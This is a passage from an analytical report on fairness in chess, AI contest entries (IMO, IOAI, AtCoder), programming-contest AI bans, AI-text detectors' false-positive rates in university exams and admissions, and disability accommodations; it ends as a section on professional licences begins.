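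Long winning streaks are weak evidence of cheating because good players meet so many weaker ones online. A player who wins 90% of such games has a 12% chance of winning the next 20 in a row, and someone who plays thousands of games will have many such streaks. In one post, Kramnik singled out a player who had won 66 of 78 games in five hours. Judging that record requires knowing how strong the opponents were and how many other five-hour sessions Kramnik had looked through before choosing this one.

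Kramnik told the Commission that the experts had misunderstood him. He said he looked for "overperforming" streaks, which are different from winning streaks, and that he had posted to request an investigation that Chess.com and FIDE had refused to carry out. He also said Naroditsky had repeatedly insulted him. But he had not fully disclosed his method, and he declined to answer the Fair Play Commission's questions. The three-member panel therefore held that the experts had not definitively proved his system unreliable.

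The panel still convicted Kramnik on eight of eleven charges. All three members found him guilty of bullying and of failing as a role model. By two votes to one, they also found that he had made unjustified accusations and had accused players of cheating recklessly or without foundation. The majority said that a post can be an accusation without using the word "cheat", if a reasonable reader would take it as one. An accusation can be unjustified without being false, so the panel did not have to decide whether anyone on Kramnik's lists had cheated.

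The panel's chair, Khaled Arfa, disagreed. He compared the case with Carlsen's withdrawal, which had led to speculation without an explicit accusation, and argued that publishing statistics is not an accusation either. He also thought Kramnik had acceptable grounds for suspicion. Among other things, he pointed to grandmaster Fabiano Caruana, who had said publicly that he had little respect for Titled Tuesday because cheating went unchecked.

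Caruana's remark is a good reason to investigate the tournament, but it doesn't show which players cheated. Even if 5% of them did, a player chosen from the list would probably be honest. Arfa's objection that the experts had only fragments of Kramnik's method was stronger. But Kramnik could have supplied the rest, and it is fair to expect someone who names people in public to show how he reached his figures.

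The FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission also noted that nobody responsible for the other detection systems uses them to publish figures about named players. A confidential investigation can find no case to answer without most people ever hearing about it, which is impossible after a public accusation. Navara told FIDE that he had suffered panic attacks, insomnia and suicidal thoughts, and that his rating had dropped by 68 points. Naroditsky's friends described him as deeply distressed and preoccupied with proving his innocence. He died in October 2025, aged 29. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death for context and did not suggest that the accusations had caused it.

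FIDE's Management Board did not complain until November 2025, although most of the disputed posts dated from 2024 or earlier. The panel took the delay as a sign that FIDE had not thought its own reputation was at risk, and voted two to one to acquit Kramnik of damaging it. A confidential procedure protects the accused only if the governing body also stops people from bypassing it. Players who believe they are losing prize money to cheats also need some sign that their reports lead to action.

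The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine, but Kramnik got a two-year ban, with the second year suspended, and twelve months of unpaid work for the chess community. He rejected the decision and said FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns", according to World Chess. He appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled the hearing for 4 December 2026 (РИА Новости Спорт, *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*, 2026). He is also suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000.

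## Mathematics, programming and forecasting contests that AI systems enter openly

AI companies openly enter their systems in mathematics, programming and forecasting contests because a strong result is good publicity. Organisers treat these entries differently. The International Mathematical Olympiad lets companies announce a score beside the human results, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence has a separate track for machines, and the forecasting site Metaculus ranks people and machines together in its Cup.

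### Gold medals beside the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to write proofs for three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) require contestants to be under 20, still at school and part of a national team. They work alone with writing and drawing instruments and may not bring computers into the room.

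An AI system therefore cannot be a contestant. A company gives it the same problems as the contestants, someone marks its answers, and the company compares its total score with the medal cutoffs.

Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Experts had first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check a proof, and the computation took two to three days (Google DeepMind, 2025). In 2025 the company's Gemini model worked from the official wording within the students' time limit and scored 35, the minimum for gold that year. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model.

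IMO coordinators, the mathematicians who mark the students' papers, graded DeepMind's proofs. OpenAI had not formally entered, and The Express Tribune (2025) reported that three former IMO medallists independently marked each of its proofs. Students' papers go through a longer process, in which coordinators write a detailed marking scheme before they see any answers, then agree each score with the student's team leaders. *IMO 2024 and 2025*, by the coordinator vEnhance (2025), repeats a joking comparison of the leaders to defence attorneys and the coordinators to prosecutors.

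The difference between the graders matters less here because a marking scheme is mostly needed for partial credit, and OpenAI claimed full marks on five problems and no marks on the sixth. OpenAI published the proofs, and a good mathematician doesn't need the official scheme to check whether a proof is complete.

The companies also disagreed about when to announce their results. OpenAI did so right after the closing ceremony, while DeepMind waited until 21 July. Willison records both explanations. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said it had respected the IMO Board's request to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked his company to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did.

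Both accounts could be true, since the IMO had no written rules for AI companies. The blog post *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* says there were no formal agreements about their participation, and that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark AI proofs on the spot. Another post, *IMO 2025* (2025), criticizes the AI results for drawing press coverage away from the students. It also calls the phrase "officially graded" a misrepresentation at best, because consulting a couple of coordinators is not the same as marking through channels that all the officials endorse.

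That criticism is too strong for DeepMind's result, which the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed. But Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power a company used and whether people helped. The two statements are consistent, because a grader can certify that a proof is correct but cannot tell from reading it how many attempts came before it or who chose it.

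### Perfect scores in Shanghai

Seven of the 666 contestants at the 2026 contest in Shanghai got full marks. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), said their AI systems did too. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO's organisers graded its answers and that the test strictly prohibited human intervention.

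This was more orderly than asking for marks at a party, but the public still had to rely on a company's account of how its system had produced the proofs.

Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits RedNote with the first perfect AI score. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported the full 42 points for each. His test was informal, but the contest is no longer much use for ranking the best systems when several get full marks. *IMO 2026 results* (British Mathematical Olympiad, 2026) puts the gold boundary at 29, so these systems cleared it by 13 points. A year earlier, the leading companies had only just reached gold.

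### What equal conditions would mean

In 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI said that its model had worked under the same rules as the students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* quotes his announcement, which lists two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language.

These restrictions were real, but equal time means little when one entrant can be copied. A company that runs 1,000 copies of a model in parallel can do 4,500 hours of work in a 4.5-hour session. According to Profit's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*, OpenAI's model explored many lines of reasoning at once. Brown said this took a lot of computing power but did not disclose the cost.

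Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, objects in Scientific American to AI systems that write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. She compares this to several students working separately and handing in the best of their answers, which would probably raise students' scores too.

The British team's 2026 marks show that pooling doesn't always help much. One member got full marks. If the other five had pooled their best answer to each problem, they would have scored 30, only one more than the best of them scored alone, because all five failed to solve the same two problems. Extra attempts are valuable when they fail on different problems.

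Human prompting is harder to measure than time. Someone who reads a draft and tells the system to try another approach has contributed mathematical judgement, even if the message is only five words long. The simplest remedy is to finalise every prompt before the problems are released.

A fair report also needs to include the failed runs. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of solving each of six problems, independently of the others. It solves three on average. There are 64 equally likely patterns of success and failure, and seven of them contain at least five successes, so the chance that the best of *n* runs solves five or more is:

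1 − (57/64)ⁿ

The table shows what happens if the company has every run marked and announces only the best.

| Runs made | Best run solves at least five | Best run solves all six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 2% |
| 5 | 44% | 8% |
| 20 | 90% | 27% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 79% |

With 20 runs, the best one solves 5.2 problems on average. The company could truthfully announce a run with five correct proofs, and nobody reading them would know that the system usually solves three. Real runs tend to fail on the same hard problems, as the British students did, so picking the best run would normally inflate the score less than in this example.

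Riehl raises a different objection. If a system writes 20 solutions and chooses one before anybody marks them, it uses more computing power, but recognising a good proof is part of its performance. The result becomes misleading when people choose among runs after learning the marks. An organiser can prevent this by registering each system in advance and publishing every registered run.

No rule can equalise the resources of an AI system running in a data centre and a teenager working by hand. Organisers could cap computing power when comparing AI systems with one another, and they can at least publish what a system's answers cost when comparing it with people.

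### A separate track with its own rules

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), where school students build machine-learning programs, scheduled an AI Models Track alongside its August 2026 contest in Astana, Kazakhstan. The track's rules deal with many of the problems that the IMO had left to the companies.

IOAI let any organisation register up to three systems, at most one of them closed to the public. The first was free and each additional one cost €25,000, though sponsors got two free. Open-weight models (which anyone can download), proprietary models available to customers, and unreleased models all appeared on the same leaderboard.

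The track had two six-hour sessions with three tasks each. Entrants received the tasks when the matching student round began and could make up to 50 submissions per task. Each organisation ran its AI on its own hardware, with no cap on computing power, but the submitted code ran on standard machines. Organisations had to declare the tools they used, including internet access and multiple agents, and were expected to publish the running time, the cost in dollars and the amount of text processed.

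IOAI's *AI Model Track* also limited what people could do. A person could start the system with a short IOAI-supplied prompt and enter another supplied prompt if the system stopped. Staff could watch, and could restart a failed service, but they could not correct or debug anything.

Nobody could withdraw after taking part in a session. An organisation had 48 hours after seeing its results to choose between its own name and a pseudonym, but a pseudonymous entry could not win an award. To win an award, an organisation also had to hand over a confidential log of everything its system had read, written and run. A jury can use such a log to look for human help that leaves no trace in the finished answer. Only models with public access could win awards, because the jury had to be able to reproduce their results, but unreleased models could still appear on the leaderboard.

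These are good rules, but a large company could still enter three systems, put its name on the best and list the others under pseudonyms. Those others would stay on the leaderboard, but readers would not know whose they were. IOAI also treats each department under a vice-president as a separate organisation when a company has more than 500 employees, so a very large company could enter far more than three systems.

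Another weakness is that IOAI publishes each system's percentile but not its score. A percentile shows where a system ranked but not by what margin, and it depends on who else competed. IOAI plans to release the tasks and data within six weeks of the contest, so outsiders can run their own tests. It also allows only itself to compare the systems with the students, which may spare the students some press coverage about losing to AI.

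Each participating organisation could nominate one person to the track's jury, subject to approval by the existing jury and the Board. Olympiads often have such arrangements, despite the apparent conflict of interest. The IMO's jury consists mainly of team leaders, who choose the problems and approve the scores. IOAI's company representatives may ask questions and propose decisions, while the Board and the scientific committee make the binding ones. Company representatives have much higher commercial stakes than team leaders, so it would be sensible to keep them from seeing rivals' confidential logs.

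The International Olympiad in Informatics, the main programming contest for school students, planned to discuss an AI competition run in a "more proper and formal way than in 2025", according to its *ic 2026 feb minutes* (2026).

### One ranking for people and machines

A shared ranking of people and AI systems is easiest to defend when nobody has to judge the answers. Forecasting contests meet this condition because the outcome shows which predictions were right. A system also cannot have memorised the outcome, since the event has not happened yet. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

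Even so, two top places do not show that a typical AI forecaster beats a typical human one. If many bots enter, the best bot's result will reflect luck as well as skill, just as the best of 20 runs does.

Scoring is also automatic in AtCoder's heuristic contests. In July 2025 OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic division of AtCoder's World Tour Finals in Tokyo. After ten hours, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak came first and the model second, ahead of the other human finalists. Ranking the model and the humans together made the result easy to understand, and AtCoder could still see which human had won. AtCoder plans two divisions for its regular long contests, which would make those results less easy to understand.

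A machine entrant can also change how the humans compete. In many programming contests a live scoreboard shows which problems other entrants have solved, and teams use it to decide what to try next. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR*, interviewed a former world champion who had set problems for an event where a company fielded an unreleased model as a "team". The organisers worried that the model would solve a very hard problem early and that human teams would then waste time on that problem. They negotiated a two-hour restriction under which the model could attempt only problems that humans had already solved.

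The model solved one problem out of 13. A machine on a live scoreboard could distort a contest because the other entrants trusted it, and that danger is greater now that models have improved so much. Fritz distorted the Dutch chess championship for a different reason, since some players refused to face it. Keeping the machine's results off the scoreboard until the end would protect the humans better and measure the model more accurately.

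### Where programmers draw the line

Most large programming sites still ban AI during their ordinary contests. Pan and colleagues studied how the competitive programming community views the ban. They interviewed 37 contestants, problem setters, coaches and site administrators, surveyed 207 contestants, and analysed the records of 336 rated Codeforces contests from 2022 to 2025.

In the survey, 89% agreed that using AI in an official contest is essentially cheating, and 88% were willing to follow the organisers' rules, but only 61% trusted organisers to enforce them fairly. Respondents may overstate their willingness to follow rules, so the gap between willingness and trust is more informative than the 88%. Contestants who think others are getting away with cheating have less reason to stay honest.

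Pan and colleagues also asked the interviewees about five uses of AI that administrators cannot reliably detect:

| Use during a contest | Interviewees' view |
|---|---|
| Translating the problem | Nearly all accepted it |
| Light code completion | Most accepted it |
| Writing standard template code | Divided, with most against it |
| Checking a solution before submitting it | All condemned it |
| Asking for a conceptual hint | Most condemned it |

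The main test seems to be whether AI replaces the contestant's own reasoning. Using AI to check a solution also lets a contestant avoid the penalties for wrong submissions that are part of many contests. Survey respondents agreed less about where a rule should draw the line. About 40% would allow minor help and 37% would not, and they were similarly split on letting stronger divisions use some AI. Compulsory disclosure had more support, with 76% in favour.

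Codeforces announced a similar AI rule on 14 September 2024. Entrants may use AI to translate a problem and for minor code completion, but they may not ask it to solve the problem, write the core logic, or find their mistakes.

The records do not show that the rule had much effect. Codeforces removed about 2 to 3% of participants for violations in its two easiest divisions, 1.8% in Division 2, and 0.18% in Division 1, its strongest division. These figures cover all kinds of cheating, and the rates did not jump after the announcement. That could mean AI cheating was rare, or that Codeforces seldom caught it.

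Pan and colleagues favour the second explanation. After the rule came in, a larger share of accepted solutions used Python, and more contestants solved problems at nearly regular intervals, which might suggest automation. Both patterns are weak evidence. A beginner may prefer Python, and a chatbot can write code in other languages. The timing measure includes people with only three accepted solutions, who may have just two gaps to compare. Someone with gaps of 20 and 25 minutes would count as suspiciously regular. Pan and colleagues accept that these patterns cannot prove that any individual cheated.

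The interviews are better evidence that detection misses a lot of AI use. One interviewee had seen users rely on AI across thirty contests without being flagged automatically. An administrator said his team could catch two hundred AI cheats in an evening, but that they would return the next week with new accounts.

Wrongful accusations are also harder to count than Pan and colleagues suggest. One site later reversed only a handful of its thousands of penalties, and they conclude that the risk to an honest participant is well below 0.01%. But a reversal requires a successful appeal, and administrators said that appeals in AI cases rarely succeed. Some people also don't appeal. One interviewee, whom a volunteer-run database had flagged for AI use, denied using AI but admitted borrowing ideas from classmates, then opened a new account instead of appealing. An innocent person who did the same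 would not be counted as wrongly accused.

### Rules borrowed from chess

Pan and colleagues propose four layers of enforcement, modelled partly on chess:

1. Software compares a contestant's online rating with their results at supervised events. A rise of more than 500 points online, combined with consistently poor supervised results, would trigger a review.
2. Experienced problem setters and coaches examine borderline cases.
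3. Reports from users and volunteer databases count as supporting evidence, without replacing a formal review.
4. The site publishes its scale of penalties and an anonymised summary of the evidence for each decision.

The first layer is much cruder than Kenneth Regan's chess test, because a programming problem has many correct solutions and no obvious equivalent of a chess engine's best move. The comparison also needs supervised results, which many online contestants don't have. It is a reasonable way to decide whom to investigate, but it isn't sufficient grounds for punishing anyone.

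The third layer also needs care. The volunteer-run database once falsely flagged a group of people because their code contained a phrase that chatbots often use. Its moderators removed the flags, but given this mistake and Vladimir Kramnik's public lists of chess players, it would be safer to keep reports confidential until the experts have finished reviewing them.

One contestant suggested an "audit lottery", in which a random sample of entrants would have to explain their accepted solutions after each round. Some honest people explain themselves badly, especially in a second language, so a poor interview alone should not justify a ban. But interviews test understanding directly, which analysis of timing or programming style cannot do, and one coach had already used them to catch students who could not explain their own code.

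## Examinations: what a pass certifies when AI can answer the questions

An examiner reads a few hours of a candidate's work, and employers may rely on the result for decades. The examiner infers a lasting ability from answers that cover a small sample of what the candidate may later have to do. An examination is valid if that inference is sound. AI help makes the inference unsound only if the certificate is meant to show what its holder can do unaided.

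Take a question from an accountancy paper. A company pays £10 million for 80% of a business with net assets worth £9 million. Candidates have to calculate the goodwill, which is the amount the buyer paid beyond its share of those assets. Under one standard method the answer is:

10 − (0.8 × 9) = £2.8 million

A chatbot can answer an accounting exam question in seconds. If the certificate is meant to show that its holder can prepare accounts unaided, a candidate who pastes the question into a chatbot gives the examiner no evidence of that. This also hurts honest candidates, because their certificates become less informative. Suppose 60% of candidates are competent and, without chatbots, 90% of competent candidates and 20% of the others pass. Then 87% of those who pass are competent. If half of the incompetent candidates use a chatbot and all of those pass, the figure drops to 69%. If every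 candidate uses one and passes, it drops to 60%, the same as among all entrants, so an employer learns nothing from a pass.

If the certificate is instead meant to show that its holder can produce reliable accounts with the software accountants have at work, using a chatbot doesn't make it false, but the goodwill question is nearly useless because almost everyone will get it right. A better exam might give candidates AI-drafted accounts containing a mistake, such as subtracting the whole £9 million and reporting goodwill of £1 million. Candidates would have to understand the calculation to notice the mistake. This works only while people catch mistakes that a second chatbot would miss, just as human skill mattered in freestyle chess only while people caught mistakes that the engines missed.

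An accountancy body may well want both abilities, but it can't test them with the same paper under the same rules.

### AI scripts in a real examination

For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted answers written entirely by ChatGPT in five undergraduate psychology modules at the University of Reading, without telling the markers. The markers failed to flag 94% of the scripts, which on average scored about half a degree class higher than real students' work. The University of Reading, in *AI generated exam answers go undetected in real world blind test*, called it the largest and most robust blind study of its kind so far.

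The study covered one subject at one university and could not show how many real students were submitting AI-written scripts. Markers might also have looked harder if they had been expecting AI. But the models have improved a great deal since then, so a repeat is unlikely to be more reassuring.

University admissions provide better evidence on that, since an admissions essay serves much the same purpose as an examination answer. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. From 2023, applicants had to declare that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, 56% nevertheless submitted at least one essay that the detector GPTZero classified with high confidence as AI-written. With another detector, Pangram, the share was 46%.

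The essays also improved after ChatGPT came out, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. An admissions officer might want to judge those qualities, but a well-written essay is now weaker evidence that the applicant can write well unaided.

Five admissions officers each read up to 100 of the essays and rated how likely AI was to have written them. If GPTZero's verdicts are correct, the officers would have picked out the AI essay from a pair of one AI and one human essay about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Their judgment is too unreliable to justify an accusation, but suspicion seems to have affected decisions. Each AI-written essay reduced an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, after adjusting for several hundred other characteristics. The office had no procedure for detecting AI, so individual readers were probably marking applicants down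 on suspicion alone. Those applicants never learned of the suspicion, so they could not respond to it.

Students also use AI widely at university. Of UK undergraduates surveyed in 2026, 94% used generative AI for assessed work, according to *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, published by the British think tank HEPI. Much of that use may be legitimate. The share who put AI-generated text straight into their submissions rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026.

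### How often detectors are wrong

Early AI detectors often flagged human writing as AI-generated. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The average false-positive rate was 61%, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025), which includes the study as a chapter. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 essays. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American 8th-grade pupils.

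The detectors probably flagged the essays because their wording was predictable. Language models tend to choose probable words, and so do people writing in a language they are still learning. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had more predictable wording than the others.

People still cite that study in arguments about detectors, but the best detectors have become much more accurate. Researchers can measure false positives by testing detectors on text written before ChatGPT, since any flag is then almost certainly a mistake. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used reviews, news articles, novels, blogs and résumés. Epoch AI, a research group, used passages by well-known authors. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, and Karr, Khvatskii and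 colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used abstracts of academic papers. Isley and colleagues had three years of applications from before ChatGPT was available.

The table gives the false-positive rates for three commercial detectors. A dash means that the researchers did not report a comparable figure.

| Human writing tested | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
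|---|---|---|---|
| 1,992 passages in six genres | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| 495 passages by well-known authors | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 5,000 abstracts from one journal | 0.02% | – | – |
| 306 abstracts in four subjects | 0% | 0% | – |
| Master's applicants (at least one essay flagged) | 0.3% | 0.8% | – |

The figures in the first row make the detectors look slightly better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off for each detector and genre after seeing the scores. A university has to choose its cut-off beforehand. Jabarian and Imas suggest deciding the highest acceptable false-positive rate, such as 0.5%, and then setting the cut-off to meet it. In their tests, only Pangram could meet that limit and still catch nearly all the AI text.

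The master's applicants are the most similar to examination candidates. Each had submitted about five essays, so the error rate per essay was lower, at roughly 0.1 to 0.3% for GPTZero. Isley and colleagues found no sign that detectors wrongly flagged international applicants more often than Americans, which is good evidence that the bias seen in 2023 is not inevitable. But both detectors can also label text "mixed" if it seems partly human-written and partly AI-written. If the programme had counted those labels as flags too, Pangram would have wrongly flagged 6% to 12% of applicants, depending on the year.

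Other products are far worse. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and found false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. *Trusting AI to detect AI* (2026), a study of more than 280,000 samples of student work, found acceptable results on long theses but systematic failures on short coursework and code. Autistic writers have also complained of false accusations, but there is little evidence so far that detectors flag them more often. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, found that a detector from 2019 flagged 1.9% of posts in autism forums and 1.5% in general ones. A student accused because of a detector's score should therefore ask which product and settings the university used.

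Among 10,000 honest candidates, a false-positive rate of 0.02% produces two wrongful flags, 0.3% produces 30, and 4% produces 400. As in chess, the share of flags that are wrong also depends on what proportion of candidates cheat.

Detectors also miss AI text, and the rate at which they do varies much more. Epoch AI found that all three commercial products caught nearly all AI text written from a simple request, but missed 10 to 18% of a harder set. When Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 AI models rewrite human abstracts, Pangram labelled between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites as fully human, depending on which model wrote them. A detector learns to recognise text from the models it was trained on, and a new model may use different words. Pangram retired the tested version on 30 September 2026, so even these recent figures are out of date.

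A marker might try to catch more cheats by running an essay through several detectors and acting if any of them flags it. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated this with 23 detectors of their own, each with a false-positive rate of about 1%. Together, the detectors wrongly flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been about 21%.

Even a correct flag may not show whether AI did the work being assessed. Karr and colleagues gave an AI only the text of published abstracts and asked it to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions of older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Karr and colleagues present this as a stand-in for permitted editing, but their prompt allowed the AI to rewrite freely, so the results don't show what would happen to a student who only corrected grammar.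 Still, the ideas in those abstracts came from the original researchers. Help with the prose may be harmless in an accountancy essay, where the marker cares about the analysis, but it could be misconduct in an English composition, where the marker is assessing the prose itself.

### Accusations in Australia and New York

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to NDTV. It was using a detector made by Turnitin, which had warned universities not to punish students based on the detector's score alone. The journalist Bergin (2025) described Madeleine, a nursing student who was on her final placement and applying for jobs when the university accused her by email. The investigation took six months. Meanwhile her transcript read "results withheld", which could have kept her from getting a graduate job, according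 to Y94's *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software* (2025).

The university called the reported figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. It stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

A quarter is a large share, but it doesn't show how many students were innocent. NDTV reported that students had to prove their innocence, while the university relied on a single AI-generated report. An honest student who had kept no drafts could easily lose under those rules, and the university would then count the case as upheld. A guilty student with a plausible explanation might have been cleared. An athlete who fails a drug test can at least challenge the laboratory's procedure.

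*Heads we win, tails you lose* (2026) argues that universities should not use AI detectors at all. A plagiarism checker can show the page a student copied, but a detector gives only an estimate that nobody can verify. The paper also argues that nobody can test detectors in real conditions, because the true origin of a student's essay is unknown. This is right about missed cheating but too strong about false positives, which Isley and colleagues measured on real applications. The first objection is more serious, because even if a detector is wrong only once in 5,000 times, its report gives a wrongly accused student no evidence to rebut.

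Before an assignment, universities could tell students to write in software that saves successive versions, so that both sides have a record of how the work was written. They could also discuss the work with any student they suspect. They should be careful about treating a missing record as proof of guilt, especially if they never asked students to keep one.

A New York court has ruled on a case of this kind. Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University, submitted a history essay to which Turnitin gave an AI score of 100%, according to the law firm Steptoe. The score estimates how much of the text AI wrote, not the probability that a student cheated. The university found him guilty and rejected his appeal. Newby denied using AI. The university considered the essay's style "too advanced" for a first-year student, but he said it reflected his learning and neurological disabilities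 and the tutoring he received for them.

On 28 January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to expunge Newby's record, Newsday reported. Newby didn't have to prove that he wrote the essay, because he had used a procedure called Article 78, in which a judge reviews whether an institution acted rationally. The decision came from a trial-level court, so judges elsewhere need not follow it, but universities now have reason to keep better evidence than a score.

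### Back to the examination hall

An examining body that can't reliably detect AI help afterwards can try to prevent it during the examination. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a British body with 257,900 members and more than 500,000 students worldwide, introduced remote examinations during the Covid-19 pandemic and ended most of them in March 2026. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating methods, particularly those using AI, had outpaced the safeguards for online supervision, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*.

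ACCA still allows remote sittings in exceptional circumstances, such as a medical need or the lack of an examination centre, as Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) explains. Most candidates now have to travel. In PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, students said Northern Ireland had one centre and Devon and Cornwall had none, and one student described a 280-mile round trip. The exception will help such candidates only if ACCA counts having a very distant centre as lacking one.

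Honest candidates therefore have to spend time and money on travel because other people cheat, and the burden is greater for those with children or inflexible jobs. They also benefit, because employers have more reason to trust a certificate earned under supervision. Some students told PQ Magazine that a lot of people seemed to have been cheating remotely. Others were waiting to see whether pass rates fell in March. A fall would be consistent with earlier cheating, but it could also happen because candidates were tired and in unfamiliar rooms.

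Oral examinations can also show whether students understand their work, but they take more staff time. If 300 students each have a 20-minute interview, one examiner needs 100 hours, and a second examiner to check the marking doubles that. A short interview also covers fewer topics than a written paper and may favour fluent speakers. Oral examinations are easier to justify for a dissertation, or for a sample of students, than for every weekly assignment.

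Supervision also limits what an assessment can validly test. A three-hour examination is a poor test of whether someone can carry out a month-long research project. The University of Sydney deals with this by dividing its assessments into secure ones, which are supervised so that staff can control the use of AI, and open ones, in which students may use it. *False flags and broken trust* (University of Sydney, 2025) describes the scheme and discusses students in Australia who had to prove their innocence after a detector flagged their work.

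Separating secure assessments from open ones is sensible because teachers don't have to police a ban they can't enforce. But a student who fails every secure assessment might still pass a course if good marks in the open ones can make up for it. A university that wants to certify an unaided ability has to make passing the relevant secure assessment compulsory. Employers would also learn more from a transcript that listed the two kinds of mark separately.

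### AI as a disability accommodation

A ban on AI can exclude candidates who rely on AI-based software because of a disability. In the United States, an examining body must make reasonable accommodations unless they would "fundamentally alter" what it offers. The Supreme Court applied this test when it ruled that the golfer Casey Martin could use a cart in tournaments.

In a recent case that did not involve AI, a candidate named Albert asked to take a closed-book examination for anti-money-laundering specialists with his books open, and the association that runs it refused. A district court agreed that open books would compromise the test's "focus on mastery of a specific body of knowledge", according to FindLaw. The association estimated that an open-book version would take six months to write and cost at least $50,000. In 2022 an appeals panel held that the district court had applied the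 wrong legal standard, and the case later returned to the appeals court. According to a 2025 commentary in Illinois Lawyer Now, the later ruling confirms that examining bodies can rely on the fundamental-alteration defence, although examiners can write open-book questions that still test knowledge.

Allowing a chatbot would usually change an exam more than allowing a book, because a candidate with a book still has to find the right rule and apply it.

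Courts often leave it to universities to say what is fundamental about their courses. Macfarlane (2026), in *The Higher Education Accommodation Mistake*, argues that this deference is wrong and turns the defence that a requirement is fundamental into "a silver bullet" against disabled students. A university that dislikes AI could indeed call any unaided task essential. But a judge may know little about what a nurse or an engineer must be able to do, so courts could reasonably leave that judgement to the university while requiring evidence for it. University of Alabama guidance suggests that this evidence might include whether the university already makes exceptions, whether similar programmes have the same requirement, and whether the profession needs it.

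The answer depends on the examination as well as the tool. The University of Texas at Arlington's *Limitations to Accommodations* has staff approve calculators separately for each course and examination, and the same approach works for AI. An assistive tool replaces the tested ability if it supplies something the examiner is giving marks for:

| Tool | In the accountancy paper | Where it would replace the tested ability |
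|---|---|---|
| Dictation | The candidate still decides what to write | A spelling test |
| Reading the question aloud | The candidate still has to solve it | A test of reading |
| Predicting the next phrase | Usually acceptable, but it might supply a technical term | A language examination |
| Answering the question | The tool does the accountancy | Any examination of unaided knowledge |

University of Oxford (2026) guidance on assistive software makes a similar distinction. It describes one program that turns speech and handwriting into mathematical notation as helping students "express mathematics, not compute or reason for them". Another program, Lightkey, predicts whole words and phrases as a student types. This can make typing much easier, but an accountancy examiner should check whether it completes "goodwill" or "impairment" before the candidate has thought of the word. Switching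 off predictions of technical terms might be enough, instead of banning the program.

According to *AI as an Academic Accommodation for Students with Disabilities*, many universities are including mainstream tools such as ChatGPT in formal or trial accommodations for writing, reading, note-taking and organisation. Help with lecture notes raises few validity problems, because nobody is certifying the notes. In an examination, the same tool could summarise a long question for a candidate with a reading disability, but it might also pick out the relevant facts, which is often part of the test. Having staff prepare and check the summary beforehand would avoid this.

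If the certificate is meant to show what someone can do with AI, every candidate has the chatbot and nobody needs special permission to use it. The examining body then has to make sure disabled candidates can operate it, for example with a screen reader or by voice.

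## Professional licences: whether an AI system can hold one

A professional licence lets its holder do work that the law forbids to everyone else, such as prescribing drugs or running a lawsuit for a client. AI systems can now pass many of the examinations that doctors and lawyers sit. But passing has never been enough to get a licence, because it is poor evidence of how someone will treat clients and does not settle who pays when the work is bad.

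### What a licence adds to a pass

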